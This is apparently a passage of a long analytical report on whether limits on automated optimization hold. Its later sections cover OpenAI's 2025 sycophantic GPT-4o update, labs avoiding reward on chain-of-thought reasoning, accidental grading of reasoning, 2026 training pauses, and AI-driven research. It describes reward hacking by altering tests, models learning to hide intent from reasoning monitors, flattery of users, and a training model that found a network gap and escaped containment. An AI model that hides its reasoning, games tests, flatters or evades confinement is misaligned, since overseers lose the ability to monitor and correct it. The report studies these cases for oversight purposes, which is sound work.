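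At least one maker has used its plan to update a locked model, Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears), and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The fixed targets guard against many small updates adding up to a large one, a risk European regulators warned trading firms about.

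The FDA applies the same idea across products. Makers usually get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed before those changes. This prevents a line of products from drifting away from anything the agency has examined.

Few makers have used the new route. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to the summary in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 28% of those plans, the public documents lacked at least one of the four elements the researchers looked for. The share of devices with a plan may be growing. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA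 Clearances and De Novos* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics counted 86 AI devices authorized that quarter and 12 records that mention a plan, about 14%. However, counting mentions is a looser standard than counting authorized plans, and the figure covers only three months.

In November 2024 an FDA official said that the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. The limit had held without exception until then, and it has since survived some pressure. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* notes that the FDA recently refused a petition to exempt software that detects disease on scans from its usual review. A company that had set the same limit for itself could have made that exemption on its own.

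A regulator can make a limit last even if it is the wrong one. It is less clear whether locking a model makes patients safer. A locked model can't learn something harmful from a hospital's data, but it also can't adjust when the hospital buys a new scanner. Eglovitch quotes the researchers' view that low use of plans may be a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

### Weak points in the evidence

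Failures are better documented than successes. The public knows how Knight's router worked because the SEC investigated the loss, but nobody writes a report when a position limit stops a faulty program after two seconds. Suppose 1,000 firms adopt a limit and it works at 900 of them. If half of the failures become public but only 1% of the successes do, outsiders will read about 50 failures and 9 successes, and conclude that the limit fails 85% of the time instead of 10%. Limits can also seem to last longer than they do, because a company that quietly drops one has no reason to announce it. Some of the limits marked "unclear" in the table may have ended years ago.

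Companies also supply much of the evidence about themselves. They choose what to count, as YouTube did with borderline videos, and when to stop publishing. The more trustworthy cases rest on records that companies did not choose to publish, such as regulators' orders, court testimony and leaked documents. The emissions data behind the Responsible Care studies also came from the factories, but the law required both members and non-members to report, so the studies could compare the two groups. No comparable mandatory register exists for automated optimization loops.

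The table doesn't cleanly separate the explanations either. The British order limits are in code, apply to rivals too, benefit the firm and are required by a regulator, so any of these could be the reason they lasted. The cases also come mostly from large American organizations, and several social media limits date from the same election.

Finally, a lack of demand for a tool can look like restraint. Most process plants did without adaptive controllers, Dutch trading firms reported no reinforcement learning in 2022, and about 95% of medical AI devices had no plan for updates. Each case could reflect caution, but it could equally mean that the product wasn't worth its price. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, the FDA stressed that its update plans are "fully optional", so a maker without one has neither broken nor kept a promise. Dabek and colleagues suspect barriers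 that nobody has identified yet, but some makers may not intend to change their models.

We can tell that an organization was deliberately restraining optimization if somebody wanted to lift the limit and was refused. The petition to the FDA is one example. Google is a weaker one, since it had a competitive learned formula ready and didn't use it. For most of the other cases, the public record contains no such request, so it is hard to know whether the organization was restraining anything.

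## Which training loops have AI labs limited, and have the limits held?

Most of the limits in the earlier cases applied to systems already in use, so customers, researchers or regulators could see at least some of the results. AI labs also limit their models during training, before customers use them. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried for longer to keep their models' written reasoning out of the rewards they train on. OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 is closer to the earlier cases because the update had already reached the public.

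### How ratings and rewards shape a model

A lab first trains a language model to predict text, then to imitate good answers written by people or earlier models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody approves the individual adjustments, so an RL run is an automated optimization loop.

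The scores come from several sources. Software can check the result of a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and engineers call the resulting scores *verifiable rewards*. The programmer Willison (2026) suspects that this kind of training is key to understanding one of that year's security incidents. For tasks without a checkable answer, a lab can use a *grader*, a second language model that scores the answer. ChatGPT users also supply a signal when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

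User ratings also create a slower loop, because OpenAI uses ratings of the current version to train the next one. This loop has a release gate, where staff decide whether each version goes live. They released five major updates in GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT.

A lab has to decide how much weight to give each training signal, and a small change in the weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatter the user. The lab's main reward gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users would give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main reward has weight w and user ratings have weight 1 − w, flattery scores higher whenever w is below 0.625. Now suppose engineers develop three improvements to the training, each of which happens to lower w by 0.03.

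| Version | w | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.70 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| With any one change | 0.67 | 0.668 | 0.632 |
| With all three | 0.61 | 0.644 | 0.656 |

An engineer who tests the changes one at a time will find nothing wrong. Repeated RL updates compound even the small final lead of 0.012. In a simple version of RL, each round multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(ηd), where d is its lead and η is the step size. With η = 1 and d = 0.012, odds of 1 to 10 become 10 to 1 after about 380 rounds. Labs often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Like the leakage term in NASA's rocket controller, this penalty can stop the drift earlier.

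### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering people.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second explanation is more useful because it identifies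 the added reward. Neither describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The update had passed several checks before release.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard tests | Generally good | None measured flattery |
| Safety tests | No blocking result reported | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
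| Expert testers | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |
| Trial with a small group of users | Users seemed to like it | People often like flattery |

The user trial was the weakest of these checks because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training has pushed a model toward answers that earn a thumbs-up, a good trial score is weak evidence that the answers are honest. A bigger trial would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update. Microsoft's index service avoids this problem by checking its estimates against real running times.

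The expert testers were an independent check, and they noticed something that made them vaguely uneasy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead, and in its second account it says this was the wrong decision.

The rollback went well. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could switch back because it still had a good earlier version, as Cloudflare did with its feature file. But ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, and the rollback couldn't undo any advice they had already followed.

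OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try new versions early. No law required any of this, but the company was under heavy public criticism.

It is harder to tell whether the new gate reduced flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written three months later, compares OpenAI's statements with its actions. A news article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers prompted the brief. Such cases show why flattery is dangerous, but not how common it is or whether later models flatter less. OpenAI could show whether they do by publishing every version's results on the same sycophancy test.

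There is better evidence that OpenAI will now block a release over behaviour. On 28 September 2026 it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. The head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released a model that did well on its metrics despite testers' doubts. However, the fault was different this time, and the decision came during intense scrutiny, a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. The delay therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a mildly flattering model when under less scrutiny.

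### Why labs avoid rewarding written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This is useful for safety because a second model can read the reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour. A common kind of misbehaviour is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for instance by altering the test its code is supposed to pass.

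OpenAI researchers argued for protecting models' chains of thought as a source of information in *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper. As they scaled up reinforcement learning, models found more complex cheats that were harder to detect. The only general remedy was for people to watch for unintended behaviour, which would become impractical as the models did more.

If a model is penalized for writing "I'll just alter the test", it can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 tasks.

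| | Cases of cheating | Visible in the reasoning | Hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the penalty | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After the penalty | 60 | 5 | 55 |

The penalty reduces cheating by 40%. The cheating detected by a monitor that reads only the reasoning falls by 94%, while hidden cheating rises more than fivefold. OpenAI's researchers likewise found that training directly on the reasoning could improve performance in the short run, but didn't eliminate misbehaviour and could teach a model to hide its intent. They therefore recommended against applying "strong optimization pressure" to the reasoning, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

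The limit restricts what the training loop may measure, so a grader should see the model's answer and actions but not its reasoning. A lab that accepts this limit gives up some short-term performance to keep the reasoning useful as a warning signal, though no law requires this.

### The accidental breaches

Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally broke the limit on training against a model's chain of thought (CoT), and both disclosed it. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, discusses Anthropic's reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and reviews OpenAI's May 2026 account in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

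| Models | Share of training episodes exposed | Chance that a check of 100 random episodes finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Not given | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, second error | About 8% | Over 99.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, where p is the share exposed. It assumes that the person checking has a complete list of episodes and knows what to look for. At Anthropic, the person checking may not have known what to look for. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that the company hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid training on the reasoning at all.

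Anthropic's larger error is the least excusable, since the company had already found a smaller error of the same kind. Redwood Research guesses that many teams were building training tasks and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that building a reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks. One simple check is to change only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and see whether the reward changes. The smaller error would have been much harder to catch by sampling, and because it happened near the end of training, it could have had more influence than its size suggests.

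In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a tool that detects such errors automatically, ran it on past training, and found errors of its own. Outsiders had inferred from the models' frank reasoning that OpenAI was following the limit. They were mostly right, but finding the exceptions required searching the training records.

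### Did the breaches do harm?

OpenAI tested for harm in two main ways. First, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in their scores. Second, it tracked a *monitorability score*, which measures how well a monitor can detect certain behaviour by reading what the model writes. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

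The first test can miss a small effect. Two graders that can't see the reasoning will sometimes disagree just because their instructions differ slightly. If they disagree on 3% of answers, as Redwood Research thinks plausible, OpenAI's comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of scores. Redwood Research guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A bias too small to detect could therefore still have acted on 1.5 billion tokens, which is 1% of 1.5% of that total.

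The second test has a different gap, which Redwood Research illustrates with a hypothetical. Suppose the model says it wants power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down each time. That is only 15 in every million training episodes (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip). The model could learn to stop mentioning such aims while staying just as open about everything else, and the monitorability score wouldn't change. OpenAI staff told the reviewers they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

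OpenAI also tested how much training it takes before models begin to disguise their reasoning. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to this training pressure than any released model had experienced, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. That is reassuring about those properties, though a model's rare admissions of bad aims might disappear sooner than, say, its habit of expressing doubt.

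The reviewers concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern they would otherwise have had about releasing the models. They saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similar aims. They also said the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively. These are personal estimates, but the review improved the public record because OpenAI added answers to the reviewers' most important questions before publishing.

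We know less about harm from Anthropic's errors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, largely because of training, but he doesn't think the accidental errors are the main cause. Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so rewarding good answers may also shape its reasoning. A lab can also pass the problem on by training a new model on an older model's text. So even perfect compliance with the limit might not keep the reasoning honest.

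By the three tests, OpenAI and Anthropic applied this limit to most of their training, but not all. Whether it worked is only partly known. It has lasted so far, in that neither lab has said it will start deliberately training on the reasoning. Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in its risk assessments, so it had less reason than OpenAI to enforce the limit.

### OpenAI's first pause

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI depended much more on its models' reasoning, because it used the reasoning to decide when to stop a training run. Its rules already required some caution during training. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks. If a model reaches the highest level, "Critical", during development, OpenAI must have safeguards even if it never plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's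 leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the first halt that summer, which was small. The company paused staff access to a model that worked on long tasks after the model failed in ways the existing tests hadn't caught.

A larger limit followed a security incident that month. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. On 7 August, OpenAI also concluded that its next major model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, which it confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

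The August statement describes a two-week pause in RL on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned RL run also remained on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to gather evidence on whether the large run would be safe. Many other tasks involving Astra were waiting to move to better-isolated computers, and safety research moved first. The statement gives no date or numerical threshold for starting the largest run, and it is unclear whether or when that run began.

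OpenAI was under considerable outside pressure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told reporters its new measures were more than a reaction to the security incident. No specific order seems to have required the pause, so it was voluntary, but only in the weak sense that repairs after a public accident are voluntary.

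### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine its actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, knew that models might learn to lie in their reasoning and said the company had designed its training to make this less likely. The monitoring rule therefore depends partly on the earlier limit that OpenAI had accidentally broken.

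OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate text. With a fixed number of chips, a lab that monitors at this rate can generate about 17% less text, since 1/1.2 is 0.83. The loss for a whole training run would be smaller, because monitoring doesn't add to the computing power used to adjust the model. Still, the loss continues as long as the monitoring does, and Twitter dropped its sharing prompt after a loss of about the same size.

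The 30-minute rule was soon tested. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a chatbot on the public internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued until someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Under the rule, staff should have stopped it about two hours earlier.

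The monitor worked as intended, but the rule about acting on its alerts did not. Nobody at Knight Capital acted on the warning emails. Someone at OpenAI responded almost at once, but evidently either had no quick way to stop the run or didn't feel obliged to stop it.

### The September pause

OpenAI abandoned the affected run. According to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to complete more *red-teaming*, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses.

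The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers continued as usual. The pause therefore delayed future products without interrupting sales of existing ones. By contrast, Facebook's emergency measures and Twitter's prompt affected the services those companies made their money from.

After the pause, OpenAI planned to start a new run rather than continue the abandoned one. The new run would include more training against this kind of behaviour, even though the old one had already penalized attempts to escape. A freeze alone would have kept whatever the model had learned.

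The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had blocked the gap at two independent layers. OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September, making it 11 days long. But according to its September statement, OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards. It announced that decision on 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted only about six days.

It is difficult to say how much the pause hurt OpenAI. The company had written in August that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But six to eleven days is short for such a project, and a company may accept a delay of that length but not one of six months. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Pausing when a rival is about to release a better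 model would be a harder test than the first two pauses.

OpenAI says it wants shared rules because of competition. In a post summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's leaders say that the pause hurt the company competitively and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Trading firms said much the same about speed. But agreeing to slow down carries legal risk. TechSpot reports that calls by the heads of both labs for slower development had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

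北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded to its own security incidents in 2026 by freezing the configuration of some RL training environments and pausing non-essential training. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. The newspaper doesn't say how much training stopped or for how long, so Anthropic's pause is harder to assess than OpenAI's.

### The controls OpenAI described in November

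OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's controls from training to release. The fullest description of these controls is in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A model passes through three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. This extends the approval required for release to employees' first use of the model in their daily work.

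OpenAI relies most on isolation during research, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Its most advanced training now runs without an internet connection, behind three layers of separation. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the work automatically.

A central system called Control Room can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The old shutdown had failed when OpenAI needed it. The new one acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into the program. In that respect it resembles a trading firm's position limit on a separate server. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models stop producing output. Cloudflare made the opposite choice for its bot detector,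 which lets traffic through when it fails. Both choices make sense, because interrupting an experiment harms nobody outside the lab, while interrupting a website harms the people who use it.

Agents can still do a lot in the 35 seconds before a stop takes effect. OpenAI mentions a research project with 10,000 agents, or copies of a model working together. If each agent acted once every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in that time. OpenAI is working to remove the delay, which exists because the computers briefly store their permission to run. Detection takes far longer. In September, monitoring took 15 minutes to raise an alert, and the run ended after nearly three hours. With the same detection time, an automatic stop would end the run after about 16 minutes.

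In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI also proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced RL run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. A safety case could expose a weak assumption before it fails, but only if someone tests that assumption. In its argument for the September run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, according to the statement that IANS quotes.

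### What outsiders could check

The main difference between OpenAI's training pauses and most of the older limits is that the public cannot see whether OpenAI has stopped training a model, only whether it has released one. Researchers could count YouTube's recommendations, and IEX's customers can measure its delay. Almost all the evidence for OpenAI's pauses comes from OpenAI, including the dates, the 20% overhead of monitoring and the 35-second stop.

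Some of that evidence is at least unfavourable to the company. OpenAI disclosed that its automatic shutdown had failed and that it had missed its own time limit by hours. Its disclosure policy also lets any employee propose publishing an incident, but if people disagree about publication, the company's own advisory group decides.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research wrote their own reports on the July security incident, and third parties test OpenAI's most capable models before release. But none of the published accounts names an outsider who confirmed that the September pause covered everything OpenAI said it did, or that the company had met both conditions before resuming. An inspector would need the company's records of which jobs ran on which computers. Electricity use wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI could have used the idle chips to answer ChatGPT users' questions.

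## Have AI labs limited the use of AI in their own research?

A training run is part of a larger loop in which staff use today's model to help build its successor. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish measurements of that loop, and leaders of both companies have said that AI development may need to slow down. But the two labs' agents did more of the research in autumn 2026 than in the spring.

### How AI helps to build AI

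Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would improve the next model. She describes the experiment to a coding agent, a model that can run programs and work on a task for hours. The agent writes the code, starts a small training run, fixes it when it crashes, and reports the result. If the idea works, staff may use it in the next large model, which powers the next generation of agents. In the extreme version of this process, which AI researchers call *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), AI systems build better AI systems without people.

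People still make the largest decisions, so the research process as a whole isn't yet an automated optimization loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that staff set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

The agents make many smaller choices without approval, and they produce a lot of work to check. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in OpenAI's research organization, or about 25 hours per person per day. Before June, they had worked less than the staff did. A researcher who spends two hours a day checking the agents' work has about five minutes for each hour of it.

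Deciding what to try next may not remain a human specialty for long. In an Anthropic experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, Claude chose the same next step as the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### What the labs measure

The two most quoted figures measure different things.

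| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Share of research and development work that Claude led | Share of 2–4 hour research tasks that agents completed unaided |
| Earlier figure | Under 1% (February 2026) | 23% (March 2026) |
| Later figure | 26% (August 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Who judged | Anthropic's own models | An AI classifier, in OpenAI's earlier series |

Anthropic published its estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. People supervised the work it counts as "led". The estimate relies on Claude models to rate Claude models' contributions, and nobody outside the company has published a check of those ratings. The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't change its direction, but the 26% figure could easily be noticeably too high or too low.

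OpenAI's figure comes from a November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The September report explains how OpenAI had measured success until then. A classifier read the agents' sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome. If 400 of 1,000 sessions were unclear and agents succeeded in 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and if they assign harder ones as the agents improve, the figure will understate the improvement.

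The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*). Longer tasks also needed more human help. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

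### How much faster is the research?

Research progress doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of code written. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers what follows if coding and other research work can't replace each other. If researchers spend half their time on coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 1/2 + 1/16, or 56%, of the original time. Research is then 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double its speed, because the other half of the work, such as choosing ideas and waiting for experiments, would take as long as before. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his assumptions, and agents now help with some of that other work too.

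In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). METR then examined the company from August to October, with access to internal data, staff and scores for unreleased models. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement.

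METR also found that AI mainly sped up researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind these findings. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but readers have to trust METR, which itself describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several interpretations.

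METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and noted that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. For Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and none thought so. Sixteen people can all say no even if about 17% of the whole staff would say yes. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model but thought that the process behind such judgments was breaking down.

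### What the safety frameworks require

Labs have set out in advance what they would do if AI took over more of their research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks as guidelines in which developers specify capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. The concern is that automated research could produce dangerous abilities faster than a lab can prepare for them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warns of a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D", as Buntz (2025) reports in *OpenAI framework*.

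| Framework | Threshold | Safeguard | If rivals go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strong security | May lower safeguards, under three conditions |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist | Same |
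| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress speeds up substantially, or AI can replace any Google team working on AI at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case for large-scale internal use | Adoption may depend on what other labs do |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI can replace an entry-level remote researcher, or two years of progress take one | Security and a written case about misaligned models, with a pause if safeguards fall short | Might lower safeguards, and would then press for regulation |
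| Anthropic, February 2026 | Two years of progress take one | Regular public risk reports and a safety roadmap | Many stronger safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |

Under its three conditions, OpenAI may lower a safeguard only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, the company announces the change, and it remains more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's wording, which leaves the company free to judge. All three companies have insiders apply the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the response, and at OpenAI, the leadership decides.

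The thresholds are far apart. Anthropic's 2025 policy estimated that effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of progress in one therefore meant 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, requires progress at five times its 2024 speed, sustained for several months, unless a superhuman research agent appears first. If METR's estimate of twice the earlier pace is right, Anthropic is close to its own threshold but would be well below that part of OpenAI's. (METR used a different baseline from Anthropic's, so its estimate can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the line.)

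OpenAI's High level may be nearer. In September the company announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds much like a capable engineer for every researcher. According to Axios, OpenAI had told reporters in August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. A lab has good reasons to revise rules it wrote before it understood the technology, but it also has the most to gain from relaxing a threshold as its models reach it.

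### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Later versions defined the thresholds for automated research more precisely, and in the 2024 version Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. The February 2026 version removed the general promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that the company now commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

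Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests for dangerous capabilities often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not introduced the regulation that Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage. A single company might be unable to achieve the security needed at the highest levels without help from the state. If a careful lab stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

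Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but told *Time* he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. His worry seems especially apt for automated research, because Claude's share of the work can rise by a few percentage points a month without any obvious place to stop.

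The promise to pause lasted nearly two and a half years, and Anthropic removed it when keeping it looked likely to become a burden. It failed the third of the three tests of whether a limit held. The argument about careless rivals may be correct, but it was about as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, so the burden of keeping the promise probably changed instead. The new policy does at least give outsiders more evidence, including the February report that METR criticized.

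### Has any lab slowed the loop?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a cap on how much of its research may be done by AI. Both paused some training in 2026 after security incidents, but a pause in training does not necessarily stop agents from writing code and running other experiments.

OpenAI has published unusually good evidence of such a limit. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems. In the following week, the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total allocation, which fell by only about 2%. Researchers had moved their experiments to other models. The limit on one model evidently did little to reduce the amount of research, although progress may have slowed by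 more than 2% because some of the moved experiments were probably worth less.

An earlier measure, intended for security, had a larger effect. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran code during training, and computing power for RL dropped sharply until teams had adapted to a more restricted version. Many projects shared the service, so researchers couldn't avoid the shutdown by changing models.

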